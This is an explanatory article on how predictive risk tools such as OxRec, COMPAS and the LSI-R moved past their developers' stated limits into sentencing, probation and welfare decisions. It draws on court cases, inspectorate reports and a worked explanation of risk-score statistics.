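# How AI research prototypes drift into real-world decision-making despite their authors' caveats

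## What counts as a research prototype drifting into real decisions?

Researchers who publish a predictive tool often set limits on its use, but institutions sometimes adopt it without keeping to them. In *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*, Fazel, Chang and colleagues (2016) presented OxRec, a formula that estimates a released prisoner's risk of violent reoffending, and cautioned that they had validated it only in Sweden. According to *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), a press release from the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), Dutch probation officers began using OxRec in 2018 and came to apply it about 44,000 times a year when advising prosecutors and judges, on a different group of people from the one the researchers had studied.

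Similar histories exist in predictive policing, facial recognition, welfare and child protection, and more recently in speech and language models. Comparing them requires a few consistently defined terms.

A research prototype is a tool, model, dataset or code base that its makers present as intended for study, testing or a limited trial. Under this definition, a short formula can qualify as easily as a large neural network. Many developers now state this purpose in a model card, a document that accompanies a model and gives its intended uses, limits and test results. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) gives examples of cards that describe the model as purely for research and unfit for production.

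A caveat is a statement by a tool's makers that limits where, on whom or for what people should use it. Some caveats rule out a use entirely, while others set conditions that an adopter can meet. Fazel and colleagues included both kinds. They wrote that the tool's accuracy did not justify preventive detention, and that countries with different prison populations needed to validate it first. An agency that validates the tool properly has met the second caveat, but the first still applies however much testing the agency does.

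The intended use is the decision, population and setting for which the makers say they built the tool. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), the proposal that introduced the format, has makers name their primary uses and users and also list out-of-scope uses, including nearby contexts where somebody might be tempted to try the model. Drift, then, is the movement of a prototype into consequential decisions that its caveats excluded or had not yet cleared. (Statisticians also speak of "calibration drift", which is a different thing: a model's estimates growing less accurate as the world changes.)

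Some makers oppose any operational use of the tools they release, while others sell them. Fazel and colleagues fall between these positions. They offered OxRec as a free web calculator, which was then in beta, and suggested that it could inform the timing of parole. A maker's commercial interest affects how far its own account of a tool can be trusted. In *Risk assessment tools in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry*, Douglas, Pugh and colleagues (2017) reported strong evidence that conflicts of interest often go undisclosed in this field, and some evidence that a tool's authors find better performance than outsiders do. Fazel co-wrote the paper and disclosed in it that he had helped to build such a tool.

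### Four forms of drift

The most obvious form is using a tool for a new decision, as when an agency takes a score built to choose who gets treatment and uses it to choose who stays in prison. If the agency already had the tool in place for another purpose, this is repurposing, and it can start without any change to the software. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits office has run an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that a personal adviser can help them. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that national auditors worried in May 2025 that information from these parents could be used for fraud control, because staff who look for abuse could open the advisers' notes. The auditors had not shown that anyone had used the notes that way.

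A prototype can also drift when it is used for the same decision on a new population. OxRec was developed using data on Swedish prisoners, an estimated 18% of whom committed a new violent offence within two years of release. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) found a rate of 43% among 1,770 people. A formula fitted to the Swedish rate will tend to understate risk in such a group unless someone adjusts it.

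Reuse is harder to see when a developer builds only part of a prototype into another product, called a derivative. That part may be code, data or weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model). The caveat stays in the original paper or on the download page, and the customer who buys the derivative may never learn that it existed.

A prototype can also drift into real decisions through a pilot, a limited trial in a working institution that is supposed to have an end date and an evaluation. When staff keep using the tool after the end date, it becomes routine without anyone having decided to adopt it.

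### A test for cases, and why Robodebt fails it

For a case to count as drift, the record should contain a caveat that predates the use, a consequential use outside the limits set by that caveat, and a traceable chain of adoption linking the prototype to that use. Many harmful algorithms don't qualify because they have nothing to do with research prototypes.

The date of a caveat matters because people can find a warning for almost any failure in hindsight. Researchers told the Dutch justice ministry in 2020 that OxRec's use of postcodes could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported. Probation officers had already used the tool for two years by then, so the service could not have overlooked this warning when it adopted OxRec, though it could have overlooked the limits stated in the 2016 paper.

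A use is consequential if it bears on someone's liberty, income, care, family or treatment by the police. This is hard to establish for advisory tools. The Dutch inspectorate did not investigate how far probation officers and judges had followed OxRec's faulty estimates, so OxRec's influence on any particular sentence is unknown, though it was meant to influence such decisions.

Documents such as a contract, a manual or an answer to parliament must show that an agency adopted a published tool, because a resemblance between the tool and the agency's software proves little. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)*, for example, Van Bruggen (2026), the state secretary for justice, confirmed that the probation service had begun using OxRec in 2018.

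Australia's Robodebt scheme is a hard case because at first glance it looks much like drift. Officials at the Department of Human Services devised it in late 2014 and early 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, averaged it over the fortnights of the year, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked for proof that the person had not under-reported, and it demanded repayment from those who could not supply it. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job, claim benefits and truthfully report no earnings. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to all 26 fortnights, so the 13 accurate reports of no earnings look false.

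Robodebt started as a pilot in 2015 and continued under several names until late 2019, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted that verdict on the day of publication, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In June 2026 a judge approved a A$475 million settlement for about 125,000 claimants. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

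The scheme does not count as a research prototype drifting into real decisions, because no maker had released a research tool and set limits on it, and the officials who designed the scheme intended to use averaging all along. Its consequences are beyond dispute, and investigators have reconstructed the chain of decisions in detail. The Department of Social Services did advise early on that averaging was unlawful, but that was one department's legal objection to another's plan. The royal commission found that the proposal put to Cabinet left out both the averaging and the legal obstacle, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they prepared the proposal.

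Robodebt automated and scaled up averaging, an old office method, so it does not count as a research prototype, however badly the scaling went. Officials did arguably push a modest tool past its limits, since the royal commission found that they had used averaging "relatively seldom" before Robodebt, as the Australian legal magazine LSJ notes. But the remedies also differ, because the royal commission recommended changes to the budget process and to the way agencies answer the ombudsman, and neither would help an agency that had never read the paper behind its software.

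### Reading a risk score

Many caveats on predictive tools are statistical, and an invented example can explain most of the terms. Suppose 1,000 people leave prison and 200 of them will commit a violent offence within two years. That share, 20%, is the base rate. A tool gives each person a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely they are to reoffend, and the prison flags everyone above a chosen threshold. Sensitivity is the share of future reoffenders the prison flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else it leaves unflagged. In this example, sensitivity is 67% and specificity is 70%, the values Fazel and colleagues obtained for OxRec over two years in their Swedish validation sample.

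| | Will reoffend | Will not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 134 | 240 | 374 |
| Not flagged | 66 | 560 | 626 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 374 people flagged, 134 reoffend, or about 36%. Among the 626 unflagged people, 89% commit no violent offence, which is not much higher than the 80% for the whole group. These proportions depend on the base rate. If only 50 of the 1,000 were going to reoffend, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 34 correct flags and 285 wrong ones, so roughly one flagged person in ten would reoffend.

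Makers often sum up a tool's performance in a single figure, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented group contains 160,000 such pairs (200 times 800), and an AUC of 0.76, OxRec's two-year figure in Sweden, means that the reoffender has the higher score in about 121,600 of them. The AUC measures only ranking, so halving every score would leave it unchanged even though every stated risk would be half what it was. Fazel and colleagues also warned that AUCs hide the different consequences of the two kinds of error.

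Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and the rates that later occur. Among people given a 30% risk of reoffending, for example, about 30 in 100 should reoffend. Calibration can fail while the AUC stays steady, so a hospital that checks only the AUC can miss the problem. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its ranking of patients, which the AUC measures, showed no systematic decline. But at the start it predicted 5.6% mortality when the actual rate was 4.1%, and by the end it predicted 7.6% when the actual rate was 2.8%.

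For this reason Van Calster and colleagues recommend local validation, in which an institution tests the tool on its own population before using it. Populations differ, staff measure the same thing in different ways, and both change over time, so a good result in one place may not hold elsewhere or later. By the rules of thumb they cite, such a test needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group, so the invented prison with its 200 reoffenders could run one, but a small prison with 20 could not. Later checks are harder once the tool is in use, because if high scores lead to help that works, some of the predicted offences never happen and the predictions look wrong. Douglas and colleagues cite a finding that researchers other than the original authors validate only 16% of new prediction models within five years.

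A score can suit one decision and be unfit for another, even if it is equally accurate in both. If a flag leads to an offer of drug treatment, the 240 mistaken flags use up money and time, though some of those 240 people may benefit anyway. If a flag leads to continued detention, 240 people lose their liberty over offences they would never have committed. Fazel and colleagues made a similar distinction. They proposed the score for "non-harmful interventions", particularly for substance use, since 88% of the people in their highest-risk group had a drug or alcohol disorder.

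Changing the threshold only trades one error for the other. The same team calculated that a lower cut-off for OxRec would raise sensitivity to 91% and reduce specificity to 41%. In the invented group, that would catch 182 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly flag 472 people. Douglas and colleagues argue that the right trade depends on the decision. Detention after a sentence has ended goes beyond what the crime warranted, so false alarms are a serious concern. Refusing parole keeps a person within the original sentence, and if that sentence was proportionate, avoiding missed cases may matter more. They defend the tools up to a point, because somebody has to assess risk by some method, a limited score may be the best available, and a low score can help a prisoner get out sooner. That defence is fair when someone chose the threshold with the decision in mind, but much weaker when the score and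 its threshold were carried over from a different decision.

### The cases that stay out of sight

Nobody knows how often research prototypes drift into real decisions. The documented cases cannot supply a rate because they come to light through lawsuits, audits and journalism, and nobody has reason to sue over a prototype that stayed in the laboratory or was used within its stated limits. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, a systematic review, reports that more than 400 instruments exist for predicting violence and offending. To calculate a rate for these, someone would have to know how many carried caveats, how many agencies adopted them, and how many of those agencies exceeded the limits.

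These cases are also discovered late. The Dutch probation service had used its recidivism algorithm since 2018, but the entry in a public database of AI incidents, OECD's *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026), is dated 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate's report appeared. A search of that database a month earlier would have missed the case.

Official registers fill only part of the gap. The December 2025 entry for *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes a "scientifically based questionnaire" in current use and leaves the impact assessment field empty. The entry establishes that the probation service used the tool, but it doesn't establish drift. The Dutch benefits office never registered its algorithm for parents.

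The known cases therefore probably overrepresent public bodies in countries with active courts, auditors and newspapers, and tools that did visible damage. We can learn from them in detail how a prototype came to be used in a courtroom or a benefits office, but not how often this happens.

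## How did scales built for treatment reach the sentencing judge?

In *Selective Incapacitation* (1982), Greenwood and Abrahamse of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation in California, worked out how a state might set prison terms partly by score. They started from the fact that people in prison cannot commit crimes outside it. If a few offenders commit most of the crime, a state could hold those few for longer, release the others sooner, and have less crime with the same number of prisoners.

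Their evidence came from a survey of roughly 2,200 men in the prisons and jails of California, Michigan and Texas, who reported how many crimes they had committed before their latest arrest. Of the men who admitted to robbery, half had committed fewer than five a year, but a tenth had committed more than 87. To pick out this busy minority, Greenwood and Abrahamse gave one point for each of seven facts about a convicted robber or burglar:

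- an earlier conviction for the same type of crime
- more than half of the two years before the arrest spent in custody
- a conviction before the age of 16
- time in a state or federal juvenile institution
- use of heroin or barbiturates in the two years before the arrest
- use of heroin or barbiturates as a juvenile
- a job for less than half of the two years before the arrest

A man with 0 or 1 points counted as a low-rate offender, 2 or 3 as medium-rate, and 4 or more as high-rate. Convicted robbers in California's low-rate group reported an average of 2.2 robberies a year, compared with 30.9 in its high-rate group.

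A simple model turned these rates into estimates of crime prevented. Suppose someone commits λ crimes a year when free, each crime has a probability q of ending in conviction, each conviction has a probability J of ending in custody, and custody lasts S years on average. That person will commit a fraction 1/(1 + λqJS) of the crimes they would have committed if never locked up. With ten crimes a year, a 3% chance of conviction, a 50% chance of custody and two-year terms, λqJS is 0.3 and the fraction is about 77%, so custody prevents about 23% of the crimes. A year in prison prevents more crime when λ is high, which is why the scale seemed so useful. Greenwood and Abrahamse estimated that California could have 15% fewer robberies with 5% fewer robbers in custody. Achieving the same reduction by lengthening every robber's term equally would have required 25% more prisoners. In Texas, where inmates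 reported far fewer crimes, even the selective policy needed 30% more prisoners to cut robberies by 10%.

Greenwood and Abrahamse had sentencing in mind from the start, unlike the makers of the later treatment scales. They warned that their work wasn't ready. They had relied on what inmates in three states remembered, and they asked for new studies elsewhere that would follow offenders forward in time. They also asked for research on whether other people take the place of a jailed robber. But they set out the steps a state would follow to adopt a policy of sentencing by predicted risk, and they argued that critics should compare its mistakes with those of judges who were already guessing at risk.

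The scale did much worse when it had to predict the future. In *Selective Incapacitation Revisited* (1987), Greenwood and Turner followed about 200 of the Californian inmates after release. The scale had scored 39% better than chance against the Californians' own accounts of their past crimes, but it scored only 24% better than chance against their later arrests. Men whom the scale marked as high-rate averaged 1.1 arrests a year, and the others 0.8. Greenwood and Turner concluded that this gap was too small to justify large differences in sentence. They didn't treat the result as a refutation, because arrests are a poor measure of crime. The men who reported the most offences seemed to get caught for a smaller share of them. Greenwood and Turner also cited William Spelman's recalculation of the crime prevented, which came to about 5% of the original estimate after allowing for the limited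 length of criminal careers and for crimes committed in groups.

The scale was little used. Visher (1986), in *The Rand Inmate Survey*, reported that legislators in some states had introduced bills for selective incapacitation in 1982 and 1983, that an experimental programme in Illinois was testing the scale, and that some police and prosecutors "may already be using the scale informally". None of these examples identifies a court that used the scale to sentence anyone. Visher's reanalysis of the survey confirmed that a small number of offenders committed a large share of the crimes, but it also indicated that the scale needed changes.

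### The LSI-R and the "just penalty"

Scores reached judges through the probation office. Before sentencing, a probation or corrections officer usually writes a presentence report on the defendant's record and circumstances. Many of these officers already used questionnaires to plan supervision and treatment, and they could include a defendant's score in the report. The makers of the two best-documented tools, the LSI-R and COMPAS, sold them for everyday use in prisons and probation, so they are not strictly research prototypes, but they are included here because they were repurposed for sentencing.

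The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) is a survey by D. A. Andrews and James Bonta. It covers ten areas of a person's life, including criminal history, work, money, family, friends, leisure and drug use. Some answers, such as convictions, come from records, while others depend on the officer's opinion, such as whether someone's family life shows "a very clear and strong need for improvement". A high total can therefore mean that a person needs a great deal of help, which is a reason for more treatment but not obviously for more punishment.

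In the 2001 user's manual for the LSI-R, Andrews and Bonta wrote that the instrument "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". They also told users not to treat it as a full survey of aggravating and mitigating factors, the circumstances that make a sentence heavier or lighter. The publisher, however, recommended it to probation and corrections staff not only for planning supervision and treatment but also for helping to "make decisions about probation and placement". A judge who is deciding whether to grant probation may well be deciding whether to send someone to prison.

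In 2010 the Indiana Supreme Court had to decide what the manual's statement meant in a courtroom. Anthony Malenchik, aged 20, had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. His presentence report gave him an LSI-R score of 41, in the high-risk category, and the judge mentioned the score twice before sentencing him to six years, with two suspended. In the second remark the judge seems to have described a risk of reoffending "which is quite high according to the LSIR", but the transcript had no punctuation at the key point. The Supreme Court could not tell whether the judge was citing the test as proof of risk or as a guide to what treatment Malenchik needed.

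In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana*, Justice Dickson (2010) quoted the manual's statement, called it significant and made part of it law. A score could not count as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance or determine the overall length of a sentence. But judges could use it, and "if possible should", when deciding how a person would serve the sentence, including whether to suspend all or part of it. The court also disapproved of *Rhodes v. State*, an earlier Indiana appeal ruling that had called relying on such scores to determine a sentence an abuse of discretion. It upheld Malenchik's sentence because his long record, his offence while on probation and his dishonesty supported it independently of the scores.

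The ruling narrowed the caveat. Andrews and Bonta had said that scores should not help decide the penalty, but the court ruled out using them only to decide its nominal length. After Dickson's opinion, a score could influence whether part of a sentence was suspended, and suspending two years of a six-year term changes how long someone stays in prison just as surely as imposing a four-year term would. According to a case digest from Indiana Courts (2010), the same court repeated the manual's warning in another case, *J.S. v. State*, and added that care was needed because probation officers or other administrators, not the sentencing judge, select and evaluate the information behind a score.

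### COMPAS and its founder's second thoughts

Tim Brennan, who created COMPAS, changed his mind about its use in the courts as it spread. According to *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, Brennan was a professor of statistics at the University of Colorado when he founded the company Northpointe with Dave Wells in 1989. Wells ran a corrections programme in Michigan and had built a system for classifying prisoners in his jail. Brennan thought the LSI, the forerunner of the LSI-R, had weaknesses, and he wanted a tool that covered the main theories of why people commit crime.

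Northpointe called its tool Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its core scores draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The risk part gives three scores from 1 to 10, for misconduct before trial, any new offence and violent offences. A separate part rates nearly two dozen needs, such as substance abuse, social isolation and unstable housing. Northpointe treats the formula that combines the answers as a trade secret.

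Agencies often adopted COMPAS before testing it. New York State began piloting it with people on probation in 2001 and had extended it to all probation departments outside New York City by 2010, but didn't publish its first full statistical evaluation until 2012. Judges in nearly all the state's counties came to receive the scores at sentencing. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections introduced COMPAS across the state in 2012. One of its officials told an audience that year that staff could use the scores at every "decision point" in a "giant correctional pinball machine". The department attached the scores to the presentence report for anyone convicted of a felony.

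In February 2013, Paul Zilly was sentenced in Barron County, Wisconsin, for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in the county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer agreed. Judge James Babler then looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of violence and medium risk of general reoffending, and said the assessment was "about as bad as it could be". Babler rejected the agreement and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

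Zilly's public defender appealed and called Brennan as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. "I wanted to stay away from the courts," he said, because he cared about reducing crime and not about punishment. But he came to see how many decisions judges make, and he "gradually softened" on whether courts could use the tool. He still disliked the idea of basing a decision on COMPAS alone.

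In November 2013, after hearing this, Babler cut the prison term to 18 months, which he thought he would probably have given without COMPAS. By his estimate, then, the score had added six months. Judges seldom give such estimates, and this one is only a guess about his own reasoning. The score was also not the whole reason he rejected the lawyers' deal, because 18 months in prison was still harsher than the year in jail that both lawyers had wanted.

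Brennan's testimony is imperfect evidence of a caveat, because he described his original intention years later, under questioning, and also said that he had relaxed it. His company had a commercial interest in wider use too, although Brennan and Wells had sold it to the Canadian conglomerate Constellation Software in 2011. The Wisconsin presentence report is a better source for a written limit that clearly came before the decision, and that limit was central to the next case.

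### What the judge had in front of him in *Loomis*

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement still let the judge consider the other charges at sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) reproduces much of what followed.

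The judge had a presentence report that showed Loomis as high risk on all three COMPAS scales. The same report explained that staff should use the scores to choose people for programmes and to set conditions of supervision. It also said it was "very important to remember" that nobody should use them to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to lock a person up.

The prosecutor argued against the warning, telling the court that the high scores were all "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision, and the risk assessment tools, which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". ProPublica gives the sentence as eight years and six months in prison,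 but the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis*, gives it as six years in prison and five of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that a judge looking at the bar charts did not know whether the tool was comparing the defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Judge Horne refused. He said he had used COMPAS to corroborate what he already thought, and that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same".

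On appeal Loomis made three arguments from due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure:

| Loomis's objection | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| He could not check the score's accuracy, because the formula was secret. | He could check the answers about his record that the report listed, and dispute the score with other evidence. |
| The score described a group of similar people, and he had a right to an individual sentence. | A judge who weighs the score with other factors still passes an individual sentence. |
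| The tool took his sex into account. | Men and women reoffend at different rates, so this makes the tool more accurate, and Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it. |

The answer on secrecy is the weakest of these. Loomis could confirm that an officer had entered the right number of arrests, but not how much each arrest added to his score or whether the weights made sense.

### The warning the court required

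The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016 and let judges keep considering COMPAS, within limits. It adopted the corrections department's two prohibitions, so a judge may not use the score to decide whether to incarcerate someone or how severe the sentence should be. The court added that the score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and that judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Judges may still use the score to divert low-risk people from prison, to help assess whether supervision would be safe, and to set the terms of supervision.

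These rules are hard to separate in practice. The court let the score inform whether a man could safely be on probation, but not whether to imprison him. If prison and probation are the only options, finding that he cannot safely be on probation means deciding to imprison him. Horne's remarks about Loomis would fit either the permitted use of the score or the prohibited one.

Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now carry a written advisement that lists the limits and gives judges five cautions:

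- Northpointe has invoked its trade secret to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. Users must keep checking such tools and adjusting them as populations change.
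- Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing. It intended the tool for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole.

With the fifth caution, judges again see the limit that Brennan had softened. According to the fourth, Wisconsin had not validated the tool locally, although it had introduced it statewide four years earlier. The court said officials should update the list of cautions as evidence came in and, once a local validation study was done, either drop the fourth caution or explain the results.

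Horne had not seen these five cautions when he sentenced Loomis. The court thought this did no harm, because he had seen the department's two prohibitions and had given the score "little or no weight". It based the second point on Horne's own assurance at the later hearing. Babler, in a similar position, had looked back and judged that the score had added six months to the sentence he imposed.

Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack worried that the majority used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably, and insisted that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson objected that the court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy. The majority gave no reason for the refusal, yet cited the company's publications in its own opinion. At oral argument the justices had repeatedly asked how COMPAS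 worked, and the lawyers on both sides had few answers. "The court needed all the help it could get," Abrahamson wrote. She would have required judges to assess the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record each time they considered it.

### Would a warning make judges sceptical?

The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment, *State v. Loomis*, argues that warning judges about risk scores would not help them weigh the scores. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" doesn't learn which studies or how serious the questions are, and so can't tell whether to discount a score slightly or ignore it. More detail might not help much, because the formula is secret, there are few independent studies, and most judges have no training in evaluating such a tool.

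The comment also points to pressure on judges to use the scores despite the cautions. Some states require judges to consult risk assessments, and the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, endorses the practice. People tend to give expert-looking numbers more weight than other evidence. They also anchor on such numbers, so a figure they have seen pulls their later estimates towards it even when they know it is weak. A judge could read all five cautions, sincerely try to set the score aside, and still pass a longer sentence because of it. The comment favors excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting their use until better studies exist.

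The court expected judges to overrule scores that did not fit the person, as the corrections department expected its own staff to do in about 10% of cases. It also thought that requiring judges to give independent reasons for a sentence would limit the score's influence. The state's lawyer had likewise told the justices that the score alone should not determine a sentence. But requiring other reasons does little to prevent anchoring, because a judge can nearly always find reasons in a criminal record, and they will sound the same whether or not the score has added a year to the sentence.

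The company's defence concerned accuracy more than purpose. ProPublica had compared COMPAS scores with later charges for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had labelled 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that the analysis was wrong and misrepresented its model's performance. Broward County uses the scores for release before trial and not at sentencing, so these figures do not measure errors in Wisconsin's presentence reports. They are still relevant to the change of purpose, because a mistaken "high" label harms a defendant far more at sentencing than in treatment planning, and if one group is mislabelled more often, it also bears more of the extra imprisonment.

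Defenders of risk scores can reasonably point to Virginia, which has given judges a different tool for non-violent offenders since 2002. In 2014, judges using it sent nearly half of those defendants to alternatives to prison. Brennan and the LSI-R's developers might not have objected to this use, though we can't tell from the figure how many of these people would have avoided prison anyway. Mark Boessenecker, a Californian judge who trains other judges, finds scores useful for filling scarce treatment places. He warns colleagues that a man who has molested a child every day for a year might score low because he has a job, while a homeless drunk scores high. He thinks scores help with setting the conditions of probation but do not settle who belongs in prison.

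Other evidence on judges is limited. John Hurley, who handled most pretrial release hearings in Broward County, found the scores helpful when he was new to the job but later stopped relying on them. ProPublica found that people there with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial. Poverty could explain this, since poorer defendants may score higher and also struggle to pay for release.

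All of this predates the Wisconsin advisement, so it doesn't show whether the warning changed any sentences, or how many courts still received COMPAS scores in 2025 and 2026. A fair test would compare defendants with similar records whose scores fell just above and just below the line between "medium" and "high", before and after July 2016. If the warning worked, the gap between their sentences should have shrunk. Abrahamson's rule would have made the results easier to interpret, because every judge would have had to write down what they made of the score, while the majority asked only for their other reasons.

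## What went wrong when Dutch probation adopted a published Oxford formula?

Wisconsin's judges received COMPAS scores from a secret formula that nobody had tested on the state's population. The Dutch probation service avoided both problems when it adopted OxRec. The developers had published the whole formula, and the service asked them to test it on Dutch cases before officers began using it in 2018. Yet the service never applied it correctly, according to the Dutch justice inspectorate's report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026). Some of the faults were local programming mistakes, while others came with the version the developers had recommended.

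### How OxRec turns answers into a percentage

Fazel and colleagues built OxRec in 2016 from the records of 47,326 people who left Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They fitted the formula to 37,100 of them and tested it on the other 10,226, who came from different parts of the country. They followed each person from release until a first new conviction for violence, death, emigration, a return to prison or the end of the study.

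The researchers could therefore follow some people for years but others only for months, so a simple count of reoffenders would be misleading. They used Cox regression, which models the rate of reoffending among people who have not yet reoffended. Each person contributes to the estimate for as long as they are followed.

The method assumes that each characteristic multiplies this rate by a fixed amount. Each characteristic has a coefficient estimated from the data, and the formula adds up the coefficients that apply to a person. If the total is b, that person's rate is exp(b) times that of a reference person, where exp(b) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power b. In the formula for violent reoffending, drug misuse has a coefficient of 0.4117. Since exp(0.4117) is about 1.5, drug misuse raises the rate by about half if everything else is equal.

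To get a probability, the formula also needs S, the share of reference people who get through the period without reoffending:

risk = 1 − S^exp(b)

Suppose S is 0.81, so the reference person's risk is 19%. Doubling the rate is like living through the same period twice, so someone with twice the rate has a 0.81 × 0.81 chance of not reoffending, or about 66%, and a risk of 34%. The team's online calculator gave a percentage like this and a label of low, medium or high risk.

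### Limits and invitations in the same paper

Besides rejecting preventive detention and asking for validation outside Sweden, Fazel and colleagues wrote that the tool had "low predictive accuracy at the individual level". They expected it to do worse the more another country's prisoners differed from Swedish ones. They ruled it out for forensic psychiatric patients and thought its use might need to be limited for juveniles, minority groups, and people convicted of homicide or child sex offences. They had not validated it in community settings.

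In the same discussion, the authors suggested much wider uses than the "non-harmful interventions" they recommended in their summary. They said OxRec could inform the timing of parole and help set its conditions, and that probation services and American caseworkers who plan sentencing and release could use it. They counted it as a strength that "any health-care professional or criminal justice professional" could use the tool.

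These messages are hard to reconcile. A later parole date means more time in prison, so it is not a non-harmful intervention. A probation manager could have read the paper carefully and still found support for adopting the tool. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the developers' website offers the questions for information and not for professional use.

### A local test that kept the Swedish weights

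The service commissioned a Dutch validation, as recommended in the 2016 paper. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019) tested OxRec on 15,401 people from 2011 and 2012: 9,072 who had left prison and 6,329 convicted people whom probation officers had assessed outside prison. The AUC for violent reoffending was 0.68 in both groups, down from 0.76 in Sweden. Beaudry and colleagues later obtained 0.71 in England.

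The unmodified formula also predicted far too much reoffending. Within two years, 44% of the Dutch prisoners had committed a new offence, compared with 59% of the Swedish prisoners and 28% of the Dutch non-prisoners. The team had planned up to three repairs: changing S to match Dutch rates, multiplying all the coefficients by one common factor, and estimating every coefficient afresh. They stopped after the second because the predicted totals then matched the observed ones, and because they wanted to test the tool rather than build a new one. The Dutch version therefore has a Dutch baseline, but the weight of a drug problem relative to age, for example, still comes from Swedish prisoners released between 2001 and 2009.

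The Dutch version lacks two of the formula's items. It omits immigrant status because using it could amount to discrimination, and it omits severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because the Dutch records had no data on it. The developers gave everyone 30.75% of the coefficient for immigrants, since 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners were immigrants, and assumed that nobody had a severe mental illness. These substitutions do little harm when the aim is to get a group's average right. But the second makes the score too low for an individual with psychosis, and the officer has no way of entering the diagnosis.

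The labels also predicted violent offending poorly, even when the score was calculated correctly. The validation study used thresholds of 30% for "high" risk of violence and 10% for "medium". Only 12% of the prisoners who went on to commit a violent offence had scored "high". 91% of them had scored at least "medium", but so had 68% of the prisoners who committed no violent offence.

Fazel and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the validation of OxRec "supports its translation into routine practice". They added that live use should rely on more precise definitions than the old records allowed, and that the tool "cannot be used to monitor risk in the community" because it assesses risk only once, at release. Dutch officers were already using OxRec when the paper came out in January 2019.

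Every advisory report had to include an OxRec score, and officers also used the tool in supervision cases. Compared with what the developers had written, the practice looks like this:

| Developers' limit or condition | Dutch practice |
|---|---|
| Low accuracy for individuals (2016) | Each person's percentage and label went to the prosecutor and judge |
| Preventive detention not justified (2016) | Probation advice could affect detention before trial |
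| Validate in countries with different prisoners (2016) | The service commissioned a validation before use |
| Use more precise definitions in practice (2019) | 11 of 13 items still differed from the original definitions |
| Do not monitor risk in the community with it (2019) | Officers used it in supervision cases |

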